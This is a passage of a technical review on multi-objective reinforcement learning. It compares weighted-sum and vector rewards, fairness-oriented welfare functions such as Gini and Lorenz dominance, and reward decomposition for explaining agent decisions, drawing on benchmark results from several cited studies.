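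The disagreement returns if the numbers are already utilities. Applying a concave function to them then gives extra priority to the worse-off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. This can override what everyone prefers. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, one policy gives 81 to one person and 9 to the other, and a second gives 64 and 25. Under both, a fair coin toss decides who gets the larger amount. Each person expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. The sum of square roots is 12 for the first and 13 for the second, so a prioritarian who judges results would choose the second. A prioritarian could defend this choice because someone is certain to end up with only 9 under the first policy.

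Concave utilities therefore resolve the complaint about plan C when the original numbers were amounts of goods, but they don't resolve Diamond's objection, because the coin toss and plan A still have the same expected total of 3.16.

They also don't always make a step-by-step reward sufficient. If Ruth and Sam can save what they receive, the square root has to apply to each person's total over the run. After two rounds, the total utility is then 6.32 for taking turns and 5.66 for choosing C twice. An agent that adds up the square roots from each round would get 6.32 for taking turns and 8 for choosing C twice, so it would wrongly choose C. Even a utilitarian designer would have to keep separate running totals for Ruth and Sam.

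## Simulations of what weighted sums lose and what vector rewards cost

Deep Sea Treasure is the most familiar test problem in multi-objective reinforcement learning. The agent steers a submarine through a small grid to one of ten treasures on the sea floor. Each step costs one unit of time, more distant treasures are worth more, and the run ends at the first treasure the submarine reaches. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the original treasure values, and the shortest route to each treasure gives its cost in steps:

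| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

All ten treasures are on the Pareto front, but *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that weighted sums can select only two of them. The agent heads for the treasure worth 124 if the weight on treasure is above about 0.13, and takes the one worth 1 next to the start if the weight is lower. On a plot of treasure value against steps, the other eight fall below the straight line between these two. At 14 steps, the line is at a value of about 90, but the treasure there is worth only 50.

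Suppose the submarine has enough air for 14 steps. The best treasure within reach is worth 50, but an agent maximizing a weighted sum would choose only the treasure worth 1 or a fatal trip to the one worth 124. Choosing randomly between those two could average 14 steps and a treasure of 90, but the air would run out in 72% of runs. However, an engineer could add a clock to the state and give no reward for treasures collected after step 14. An agent with this scalar reward would bring back the treasure worth 50.

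How much weighted sums lose also depends on how researchers set the treasure values and draw the map. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a version in which weighted sums can reach four of the ten best policies. With the different treasure values in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020), an agent trained on weighted sums found eight of the ten, and a method that kept the objectives separate found all ten. The paper attributes the two missed policies to the choice of weights. *Dynamic Weights* redraws the map so that each treasure is best for about a tenth of all weights.

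Vector methods can reach the dents in several ways. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) trains a neural network on records of the agent's behaviour to predict the action taken at each step from the state, the number of steps remaining and the returns that followed. A user can then ask for a treasure of 50 in 14 steps, and the network chooses actions without using a weighted score.

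### Planning with running totals

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, measure the loss with a non-linear utility applied to each run, which is the ESR criterion. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), needs a complete model of the environment and works backwards from the end of the run:

1. Round the running total of each objective down to a multiple of some number α, so that only finitely many combinations of totals are possible.
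2. With no steps left, set the value of every state and combination of totals to the utility of those totals.
3. With one step left, try every action in every state and combination. Add the action's rewards to the totals, look up the values of the states it may lead to, and store the action with the best average.
4. Repeat this for two steps left, then three, and so on back to the start.

Without discounting or rounding, the rule for t steps left is

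$$V(s,\mathbf{z},t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{r}(s,a),\,t-1\big), \qquad V(s,\mathbf{z},0)=u(\mathbf{z})$$

where z is the vector of running totals. Peng and colleagues prove that, for a smooth utility function, fine enough rounding brings the result as close to the best possible ESR as desired. The cost grows quickly with the number of objectives. In a run of 100 steps with α = 1, each extra objective multiplies the bound on the work by 100.

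In the main test, a taxi has 100 steps to serve several queues of passengers in a 15-by-15 grid, and each queue is an objective. The scores below are Nash welfare (here, the geometric mean of the queues' totals), averaged over ten random initialisations. The rotating policy also has a model of the environment and serves each queue for an equal share of the time. Welfare Q-learning learns by trial and error and takes past rewards into account.

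| Queues | RAVI | Rotating policy | Welfare Q-learning | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 5.34 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.12 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |

The zeros mean that at least one queue got no rides, even if the taxi served others. With two queues and a welfare function close to the plain average, the equal-weight sum scored 7.83 and RAVI scored 9.63.

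Peng and colleagues tested the weighted sum only with equal weights. This probably matters little in the taxi task, since other weights would mostly change which queue gets the rides. It matters more in their second task, where the agent collects resources among enemies and its utility falls steeply once it has taken more than 2 units of damage. RAVI scored 3.40 there, welfare Q-learning 1.44 and the equal-weight sum 1.20. A heavier weight on damage might have closed much of the gap between the sum and RAVI.

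RAVI also lost a few comparisons. When the score was the total of the worst-off queue, RAVI got 3.00 with two queues and the rotating policy got 4.07. An exact solution would score at least as high as any other policy, so RAVI's approximations must have lowered its score. Another sign is that RAVI scored only 3.31 with three queues on another of the study's welfare functions, even though that function is almost identical to Nash welfare.

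RAVI is a planning version of the running-totals approach, so its advantage comes from the non-linear utility and the memory of past rewards. A scalar reward can also have both, so the comparison is weaker evidence against scalar rewards than it may seem.

### Average vectors can hide the best action

Most agents have no model of their environment, so they must estimate from experience what follows each action. With a vector reward, the estimate is usually an average vector. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues show that applying a non-linear utility function to this average can favour the wrong action, a problem they call value function interference.

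In their example, the utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. The first action yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 14 − 5 = 9. The second action always yields (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 16 − 9 = 7. The first action is therefore better under ESR. But the agent stores the average of that action's two outcomes, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so it prefers the second action. Vamplew and colleagues tested a multi-objective version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. At learning rates of 0.7 or less, all but one of the trials ended with the wrong action.

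The second action is the right one under SER, so this agent could be described as optimising a different criterion, but the problem also occurs where nothing in the environment is random and the two criteria agree. Suppose the agent first chooses between state B and state C. In B, one action yields (7, −1, −5) and the other (7, −5, −1), and both have a utility of 9. The best action in C yields (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. The agent should go to B, but Q-learning usually breaks ties at random, so the agent's estimate for going to B drifts towards (7, −3, −3) and it goes to C instead.

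Always breaking ties the same way prevented the wrong choice in almost 30% of all trials, though some settings still failed. Lowering one of the tied rewards by 0.0001 let the agent find the best policy in almost every trial. This suggests that the purest form of the problem will rarely arise in tasks with finely graded rewards, where exact ties are rare. But Vamplew and colleagues point out that agents based on deep neural networks change their preferred action very often during training, which could mix different outcomes in the same way. A weighted sum avoids this form of the problem because the average of two vectors with equal scores has the same score.

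Non-linear utility also makes an agent more sensitive to overestimation, a common error in Q-learning. Vamplew and colleagues took the ten best policies of their Deep Sea Treasure version, added errors to the true values and checked which policy each utility function selected. Adding the same amount to every value never changed the choice under a weighted sum. It changed many choices under a rule that maximises treasure subject to a time limit, and with large errors almost all of them were wrong. For example, with a limit of 13 steps, a policy that takes 14 steps and collects treasure worth 18.5 should rank eighth. If the agent overestimates every value by 2.5, the policy seems to take 11.5 steps and ranks first. Tchebycheff scalarisation was more sensitive to these errors than the weighted sum but less sensitive than the time-limit rule.

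When each policy had its own random error, the weighted sum also made mistakes, though far fewer than the rule with the limit. Tchebycheff scalarisation made more mistakes than the weighted sum but, when the errors were large, lost slightly less utility relative to the worst possible choice. Errors therefore don't affect all non-linear functions equally, and they affected hard limits the most in these simulations.

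Vamplew and colleagues suggest two remedies for interference. The agent could learn the whole distribution of return vectors for each action and apply the utility function to each outcome before averaging. Or it could learn from a scalar reward based on running totals, as Cai and colleagues proposed, which may also reduce the sensitivity to overestimation. With a scalar reward, however, the agent no longer learns separate values, so it can't learn several policies at once or give the more detailed explanations that those values might support.

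### A limit that applies across runs

Random events make SER difficult in a different way. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy problem called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, and on each leg it can fly directly, take an indirect route or teleport. Faster options are riskier. The user wants the fastest policy that brings the ship home in at least 88% of runs. The best policy takes the direct route out and the indirect route back.

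Multi-objective Q-learning found the best policy in only one of 20 runs. The reward for success arrives only at the end, so when the ship reaches B its running total for success is zero whichever route it took. The agent therefore chooses the return leg as if the outward leg had carried no risk. It always returns directly, because direct flight meets the 88% limit on that leg alone. It can then stay within the limit overall only by flying out indirectly, which is slower than the best policy.

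Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to remove noise from the estimates, but this did not help, and all 20 runs settled on the slower policy. They then tried three changes to the method, again with a falling learning rate.

The first was to give a reward of −1 for failure, which signals the risk to the agent as soon as it arises. All 20 runs then found the best policy. But adding one intermediate stop on the direct route out delayed the signal, and the agent went back to the slower policy.

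The second was to record how often the agent reaches each state and what it earns in the runs that don't reach it. This also worked in all 20 runs, but it failed when Ding and colleagues swapped the times the two legs take, partly because the agent's exploratory moves distorted the records.

The third was to have the agent choose a complete policy before each run, which worked in all but one trial in every version of the task. Space Traders has only nine deterministic policies, but a task with 20 states and three actions in each would have about 3.5 billion. With a constant learning rate, even this method often ended with the wrong policy, because a few lucky runs could lift a risky policy above the 88% limit.

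Ding and colleagues compared only vector methods, so their study does not show that a scalar reward would have done better. They recommend that future work use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the whole policy at once and so avoid deciding each leg in isolation.

### How many samples a non-linear utility needs

Policy-gradient methods have their own difficulty with non-linear SER. The chain-rule method that Skalse and Abate outlined weights each objective by the slope of the utility function at the policy's expected returns, which the agent doesn't know and has to estimate from sample runs.

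Even if the estimates are right on average, the slopes computed from them may be wrong on average. Suppose the utility is the logarithm of a return, so its slope is 1 divided by the return. If the true expected return is 1, the slope is 1. If the agent's estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the slope it computes is 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33. The agent would then give this objective too much weight. With a weighted sum, the slopes are constant, so this error does not arise.

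*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) analyzes how many samples are needed when the utility function is concave. Earlier guarantees for policy-gradient methods required on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to get within ε of the best utility, while ordinary reinforcement learning needs about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 million samples instead of 10,000.

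Two methods provably close this gap. The first usually estimates the slopes from a few runs and occasionally from a large batch. It scales up the corrections from larger batches to make up for their rarity, so the average error is as small as if every batch were large. With a maximum batch of 10,000 runs, the average batch is only about 13. The second method, ordinary natural policy gradient with moderately large batches, works if the utility function is smooth enough for the largest part of the error to cancel out.

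A non-linear utility therefore need not increase the order of the number of samples required, though the constants grow with the number of objectives and the horizon length. The proofs also assume a concave function whose slope changes gradually, which excludes maximin and hard limits like the one in Space Traders. These are among the preferences that critics of scalar reward mention most often.

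### Combining the objectives later in training

Separate rewards may help even when the user's preference is a weighted sum. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one neural network that takes the weights as input and adapts its behaviour to them. Their method, D³PO, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

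PPO estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. Most multi-objective versions first combine the advantages into a weighted sum and then apply PPO's limit. D³PO estimates a separate advantage for each objective, applies the limit to each one and then combines them. The order matters only when a limit is active. Suppose an action helps speed slightly more than it hurts energy use, and has already become much more likely. With the usual order, the combined advantage is positive, so the limit blocks any further change. With D³PO, the limit blocks only the speed term, and the energy term can still make the action less likely. D³PO also adds a penalty that discourages the network from behaving the same way under different weights.

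Ambadkar and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, giving each method 5 million steps. The table shows the weighted score on tasks with two objectives, averaged over many choices of weights. The last three columns come from a shorter test of 1.5 million steps, in which they removed one part of the method at a time.

| Robot | Best rival | D³PO | D³PO, short test | Without late weighting | Without diversity penalty |
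|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 234 | 248 | 247 | 238 | 242 |
| Ant | 216 | 398 | 314 | 271 | 309 |
| Humanoid | 367 | 556 | 511 | 287 | 383 |

Combining the objectives late raised the score by 78% for the humanoid, 16% for the ant and 4% for the hopper. Without either part, the humanoid network produced the same behaviour whatever the weights. On a building-control task with nine objectives, the full method outperformed the best competing method by less than 2%.

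The paper also reports that early weighting cancels 50–65% of the total size of the advantages. This is weaker evidence than the table because cancellation can be correct. If an action helps one objective exactly as much as it hurts another, a user with equal weights should be indifferent to it.

D³PO still maximises a weighted sum, and Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot reach concave regions. Its results therefore support a practical version of the claim about lost solutions. For these robots, every user in the test had a suitable scalar reward, but methods that combined the objectives early did not learn the policies for those rewards within the available training steps.

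### From small benchmarks to large tasks

Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, point out that the standard benchmark is small. The submarine can reach 60 positions and has four actions, so a table of about 240 entries can hold everything the agent needs to learn, and nothing is random. Their proposed version adds momentum and a third objective, fuel, and has up to 355,740 combinations of state and action.

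Researchers know the exact Pareto front of a small task, so if a method misses the treasure worth 50, they can be sure it has missed a Pareto-optimal solution. Space Traders has only two decisions, but it can also show that an algorithm is unreliable. However, the designers of these tasks chose the numbers to expose a weakness, so the failure rates don't carry over to larger tasks.

Small benchmarks can also hide problems. Ding and colleagues observe that of the four environments in the first widely used test set, three were fully deterministic and the fourth had only one state with random outcomes. They suggest this is partly why difficulties with randomness went unreported for so long. They also note that Reymond and colleagues' network works only in deterministic environments, so its success in finding dents may not extend to tasks where the same actions can lead to different returns.

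In large tasks the exact front is usually unknown, so researchers can only compare methods with each other, and the comparison depends heavily on the score they choose. The average weighted score in the D³PO tests gives no credit for a policy in a dent, so it cannot detect whether users with other preferences lost anything. A more informative experiment would give a full search over weights and a non-linear method the same number of samples on a large task with random events, then score both with utility functions obtained from actual users. None of the experiments described here does this.

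## Simulations of fair allocation between users and districts

When Peng and colleagues' simulated taxi maximised the sum of its queues' totals, at least one queue got no rides. Other researchers have compared agents trained on a sum with agents trained on a welfare function in a wider range of tasks, some close to real public services. Their results give a rough idea of how much a fairer policy reduces total benefit.

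### Otters, traffic lights and data centres

An early comparison comes from Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*. They used three simulated tasks:

- In the conservation task, the agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone that the otters eat. It can introduce otters, control their numbers, police abalone poaching, split its effort between the last two, or do nothing. The objectives are the densities of the two species.
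- In the traffic task, the agent decides which lanes of an intersection get a green light. The objectives are the waiting times of cars from the four directions.
- In the data centre task, the agent divides network bandwidth among 16 computers, and each computer is an objective.

The welfare function is the generalised Gini function, applied to expected returns (SER). Siddique and colleagues made each weight half the previous one, starting from the worst-off user. In the conservation task, which has two species, the weights are ⅔ and ⅓. In the data centre, which has 16 computers, the worst-off computer gets half the total weight, 32,768 times as much as the best-off one. The same rule is therefore far more egalitarian in the data centre than in the conservation task.

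They adapted three standard algorithms. Two of them, PPO and A2C, adjust the policy directly, and the fair versions repeat these steps:

1. Estimate the expected return on each objective from the starting states.
2. Sort the objectives from worst to best, and give the largest weight to the worst.
3. Change the policy in the direction that raises the weighted sum fastest.

This is the chain-rule method that Skalse and Abate later outlined, with the Gini weights as the slopes.

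The third algorithm, DQN, is Q-learning with a neural network. The fair version learns a separate value for each objective and picks the action with the best Gini score. It produces a deterministic policy, so it can't use lotteries. It did well in the conservation task but less well in the traffic task.

In the conservation task, the Gini versions raised the density of the scarcer species and left a much smaller gap between the two, but their combined density was lower than that of the ordinary algorithms. In the traffic task, the Gini versions likewise had longer average waits but spread them more evenly between directions. Siddique and colleagues call this loss "limited" and show it only in graphs. By the end of training, every learning agent, including the fair ones, had shorter average waits than a fixed timetable that they had tuned over many simulations.

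Siddique and colleagues tuned the settings of the ordinary and fair versions separately and averaged the results over 50 runs (20 for the data centre), so careless training probably doesn't explain the differences. However, their ordinary agents only maximised an equally weighted sum. The ecologists who built the conservation model in 2012 had used a different scalar reward, the smaller of the two species' scores at each step, which makes sense because large numbers in one year do not make up for extinction in the next. The result therefore shows a weakness of the sum, but a scalar reward designed with balance in mind might have done much better.

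The traffic task also shows that fairness between objectives can differ from fairness between people. Each objective adds up the waiting times of all the cars from one direction. Suppose 20 cars come from the north and 2 from the east, and each group's waiting times add up to 100 seconds. Under the Gini function, this is perfectly equal, but the northern drivers wait 5 seconds each and the eastern drivers wait 50.

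### Transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam

Michailidis and colleagues use an agent to plan a public transport line on maps of Xi'an and Amsterdam. The agent moves from square to square, taking 20 steps on the Xi'an map, which has 841 squares, or 10 on the Amsterdam map, which has 1,645. They divide the squares by average house price into two to ten groups of equal size and treat each group as an objective. Each group's reward at each step is the additional share of its travel demand that the line serves. The demand for Xi'an comes from the movements of 25 million mobile phones over a month, while the demand for Amsterdam is an estimate based on population density and distance.

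With ten groups, a very large number of lines can be Pareto optimal, because each is better than the others for some group. Lorenz dominance removes many of them. Michailidis and colleagues describe a problem in which the Pareto front doubles with every added decision. With ten decisions, there are 1,024 possible outcomes for two groups, from (0, 1023) and (1, 1022) up to (1023, 0), and none Pareto-dominates another. But they all have the same total, so only the two most equal ones, (511, 512) and (512, 511), remain under Lorenz dominance. In most problems the front won't shrink this much, and in theory a Lorenz front can also grow exponentially.

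Their method, Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCN), adapts the network by Reymond and colleagues that learns from past runs to produce the returns a user asks for. LCN keeps the past runs closest to the Lorenz front, whereas the original network uses the Pareto front. Unequal outcomes with a high total still survive this selection, as plan A did alongside plan C. One variant of LCN therefore takes the highest total of any run, divides it equally and keeps the runs closest to that hypothetical outcome.

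An adjustable version lets a decision-maker relax the fairness requirement. It compares outcomes using a mixture of the sorted vector σ(v) and the Lorenz vector L(v):

$$\lambda\, \sigma(\mathbf{v}) + (1-\lambda)\, L(\mathbf{v}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

With λ = 0 this is ordinary Lorenz dominance, and larger values keep more policies. The mixtures for the outcomes (5, 4) and (8, 0) are (4, 9 − 4λ) and (0, 8), so (5, 4) eliminates (8, 0) only if λ is at most 0.25. When two outcomes have the same total, as (5, 3) and (8, 0) do, the more equal one eliminates the other only if λ is 0. Even λ = 1 doesn't restore the whole Pareto front, because the groups remain interchangeable. For example, (4, 2) eliminates (1, 3), although the second group gets less under (4, 2).

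The main fairness score is Sen welfare, which multiplies the total by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 when all groups receive the same and 1 when one group receives everything. The table gives normalised scores for Xi'an, averaged over five runs. GPI-LS trains a network on weighted sums with many different weights. Michailidis and colleagues ran it with at most six groups because it became too slow.

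| Groups | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCN | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Reymond and colleagues' network | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| GPI-LS | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.20 | – | – |

Scoring outcomes by Sen welfare favours LCN. Under the usual formula for the Gini coefficient, Sen welfare is a generalised Gini function, so an outcome that Lorenz-dominates another always scores higher. With two groups, for example, Sen welfare is 1.5 times the worse-off group's share plus 0.5 times the better-off group's.

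More surprisingly, LCN also beat the original network on the average weighted-sum score, which has no such bias, when there were more than six groups. With ten groups, the original network had to learn more than 60 policies, while LCN kept fewer than ten. Narrowing the search to fair policies seems to have helped even users who care only about a weighted sum, presumably because the network had fewer policies to learn.

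This is weak evidence against scalar reward. The original network also keeps the objectives separate, so the closest comparison is between two vector methods. Michailidis and colleagues searched 100 combinations of settings to tune the methods, but gave each only 30,000 training steps, whereas earlier experiments with GPI-LS on large tasks had run for more than 200,000. They also did not train an agent on the plain total alone, so their results don't show how much lower the total is for a fair line than for the most efficient one. The total is a sum of percentages, not a number of passengers, so serving 10% of a group that makes 1,000 trips counts as much as serving 10% of a group that makes 10,000.

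With ten groups in Amsterdam, LCN's Gini coefficient was still 0.57, compared with 0.74 for the original network. A single line of ten steps probably can't reach enough districts to serve all ten groups equally.

Lorenz dominance also does not distinguish a line that favours the richest districts from one that favours the poorest by the same margin. Many planners would prefer the second, especially if fewer people in the poorest districts own cars. The adjustable version lets a decision-maker set how strict the fairness requirement is, but no planners or residents helped choose the level.

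### What memory and randomness add

Siddique and colleagues (2025) train one network for many different sets of Gini weights, so a user can choose the weights after training. They adapt Envelope, which does the same for weighted sums, by replacing the weighted sum with the Gini function. A second version adds the running totals of past rewards to the state, and a third also samples its actions from learned probabilities.

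They tested these versions on the otters and abalone, on a small grid where the agent collects gold, gems and stones, and on a simulated shop that chooses advertisements for seven products. The fair versions had higher Gini scores than Envelope, GPI-LS and Reymond and colleagues' network in all three tasks. The version with both memory and randomness scored highest in the conservation and collecting tasks.

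They also measured hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies offers better and more varied trade-offs:

| Version | Conservation (×10⁴) | Collecting (×10⁵) | Advertising (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope (weighted sums) | 2.35 | 17.5 | 10.6 |
| Gini function | 2.22 | 16.9 | 10.5 |
| Gini function, memory | 2.34 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Gini function, memory, randomness | 2.91 | 24.4 | 10.6 |

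The Gini function alone lowered hypervolume by 3–6% in the first two tasks. Memory offset most or all of this loss, and randomness raised hypervolume well above Envelope's. In the advertising task, the differences were much smaller than the variation between runs.

The 2025 tests do not include a policy that randomises without memory, so they cannot show that fairness itself requires memory. Randomised policies do not need memory under SER, and memory may have helped in these tests mainly because a deterministic agent needs it to take turns between objectives.

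The collecting task also shows why inequality is a poor measure on its own. Reymond and colleagues' network and GPI-LS had low inequality partly because they collected little of anything. The version with both memory and randomness had more inequality than the other fair versions, but it had the highest Gini score because it collected more overall.

The connection between this task and fairness to people is less clear. Nobody is treated unfairly if the agent leaves the stones on the ground, and since a stone is worth 0.4 and a gem 1, a collector who wants the most valuable collection has little reason to balance them. The task tests whether an algorithm can optimise the Gini function the researchers chose, not whether that function is the right one.

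### Correcting a trained agent while it is in use

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, start with an agent that has already learned to maximise the sum. They leave it unchanged and correct its choices as it acts:

1. Record runs of the trained agent, with some random actions mixed in.
2. Compute the running total of each objective, and how much each step changed the Gini score of these totals.
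3. Train a second network to predict how much each action will eventually add to the Gini score, given the state and the running totals.
4. During use, make actions with higher predictions more likely.

If z is the vector of running totals, Q the prediction and k the strength of the correction, the new probability of an action is proportional to

$$\pi(a \mid s)\; e^{\,k\,Q(s,\mathbf{z},a)}$$

The second network learns from the scalar ESR reward that uses running totals, so the agent again needs its separate rewards after training. Siddique and colleagues argue that fairness should apply to expected returns (SER), although this reward measures ESR. The Gini score of an average outcome is never lower than the average Gini score, so raising ESR raises a lower bound on SER.

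In the conservation task, the corrected agents had the least inequality and the largest minimum populations, and their totals remained competitive. They often matched or beat agents trained on the Gini function from the start. The results were quite different on a grid with four crops that regrow at different speeds. The table shows the PPO agents' results, averaged over evaluation runs. The last column gives the Gini scores calculated from these averages, assuming each weight is half the previous one, as in the 2020 study. Two of the scores are ranges because the paper doesn't list the amounts for the middle two crops.

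| Agent | Total | Least-collected crop | Most-collected crop | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 700 | 0.01 | 700 | 47 |
| The same agent, corrected | 804 | 0.03 | 724 | 59–64 |
| Trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 | 79–87 |

Training on the Gini function made the harvest much more balanced but reduced the total by 31%. The corrected agent still got 90% of its reward from one crop, probably because the original agent had learned to visit almost nothing else. Multiplying a tiny probability usually leaves it small, and reaching another crop may take several unlikely moves in a row.

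The corrected agent also collected 15% more than the original, which was trained only to maximise the total. The original therefore can't have learned the best policy for the total. The correction also raised the total for the other two algorithms, from 600 to 695 for A2C and from 530 to 639 for DQN. A well-trained scalar agent would have collected at least 804, and the fair PPO agent collects at least 40% less than that. The weak baseline makes the correction look better than it is and the loss in total reward from fairness look smaller.

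Training on a welfare function doesn't guarantee a fair result either. The A2C agent trained on the Gini function collected 613.5 in total, 613.3 of it from a single crop, so its harvest was as unequal as that of the A2C agent trained on the sum.

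## Tests of whether separate objectives make decisions easier to explain

When an agent neglects a crop or a queue of passengers, its users will want to know why. Suppose that the robot in Hayes and colleagues' example, which broke a vase rather than risk hitting the family dog, has learned separate values for time, property and animal safety, with the weights already included:

| Action | Time | Property | Animal safety | Total |
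|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight | 9 | −6 | 0 | 3 |
| Swerving | 8 | 0 | −7 | 1 |
| Advantage of going straight | +1 | −6 | +7 | +2 |

The totals show only that going straight was better by 2. The separate values show that the robot expected to break the vase and that the danger to the dog outweighed this.

The owner can now work out that the robot would swerve if the loss on animal safety from swerving were less than 5. Suppose the loss of 7 is a 0.5% chance of hitting the dog multiplied by a penalty of 1,400. The robot would then swerve if it estimated the chance at less than about 0.36%, or if the penalty were below 1,000. If the robot overestimates the chance, it needs more experience with dogs. If the penalty is too high, someone has to lower it, because more training with the same reward won't help.

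The −7 alone does not show whether the prediction or the weighting is wrong, because it combines the two. Mannion and colleagues suggest a type of reward that separates them. The agent receives 1 on an objective when an event such as a collision happens and 0 otherwise, and a separate utility function expresses how bad the event is. If the event can happen only once and there is no discounting, the value of that objective is the probability of the event.

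### Finding the smallest sufficient set of reasons

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turn this kind of comparison into a general method. Their agent still chooses the action with the highest total, but it learns a separate value Q_c(s, a) for each type of reward c. This is the return of that type that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The reasons for preferring action a₁ to action a₂ are the differences

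$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2), \qquad \sum_c \Delta_c = Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$$

Some agents have many types of reward. The reward that OpenAI used for the video game Dota 2, for example, added up more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the drawbacks:

1. Add up the drawbacks of the chosen action. For the robot, this is the 6 points lost on property.
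2. Select advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds the drawbacks. Animal safety is worth 7, so it is enough on its own and the explanation can leave out time.
3. Remove the smallest selected advantage and add up the rest. Then select drawbacks, starting with the largest, until they exceed this sum. For the robot, removing animal safety leaves 0, so the damage to the vase is enough.

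The last step shows why every selected advantage is necessary. If an action had advantages of 4, 3 and 1 and drawbacks of 5 and 1, the explanation would include the 4 and the 3 as advantages and the 5 as a drawback. Without the 3, the remaining 4 would not outweigh the 5.

These explanations are only as good as the separate values, and some learning methods get those wrong. In 2017, van Seijen and colleagues proposed the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) to speed up learning. It updates each value as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on. The method that Juozapaitis and colleagues use first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state s′, and then updates every value on the assumption that the agent takes it:

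$$\text{HRA: } \; Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Decomposed: } \; Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+})$$

(The arrow means that the agent moves its estimate towards the quantity on the right.)

In a small grid with gold, treasure and cliffs, an agent trained with HRA stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until the run ended. HRA calculated the value for gold as if the agent would go for the gold next, and the value for treasure as if it would go for the treasure. Walking into the wall seemed to keep both options open, so its total value was higher than that of taking the treasure and ending the run. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their own method converges to the best policy and to the correct value for each type of reward when the agent stores its values in a table, but the proof does not cover agents that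 use neural networks.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also applied the method to Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket that has to land safely. Its designers had added "shaping" rewards for progress such as slowing down and approaching the landing pad. The separate values showed that these extra rewards determined almost all the agent's decisions, even close to the ground, where the risk of a crash should have mattered most. In the HRA version, the separate values also showed that the agent predicted large positive values for penalties, which can never be positive. The researchers traced this error to the training algorithm. Both problems would be hard to see in a total. However, the people who found them had built the tool, so the examples don't show how well other engineers would do with it.

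### What an agent trained on the sum can still report

A defender of scalar reward can reply that none of this requires the agent to stop maximising a sum. For any fixed policy, the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

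The split is exact. A designer can train the robot on the total reward and then, without changing its policy, record the separate rewards as it acts and train additional networks to predict them. The robot can then report the same +1, −6 and +7. The vase example is therefore a good argument for keeping the separate rewards, but not against maximising their weighted sum.

The critics are right that an agent trained on a scalar reward can explain little if nobody kept the reward's components, but the program that computes the reward often still contains them. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses a language model to explain agents, has the model rewrite the reward in this program as a list of named components. This can't work if the reward arrives as one number, such as a customer's overall rating.

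The new predictions also have to cover actions the agent normally rejects. A robot that never swerves near a dog provides no data on what happens when it does, so the designer has to make it try such actions, perhaps in a simulator. An agent with a vector reward has the same problem.

The exact split also requires the utility to be a weighted sum. Suppose the utility is instead the smaller of Ruth's and Sam's totals, and a decision raises both from 2 to 5, so the utility rises by 3. Raising Ruth's total first changes nothing, and raising Sam's then adds 3, so all the credit seems to belong to Sam's gain. In the opposite order, it seems to belong to Ruth's. Averaging over the two orders gives each gain a credit of 1.5, but this is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't describe how the agent decided.

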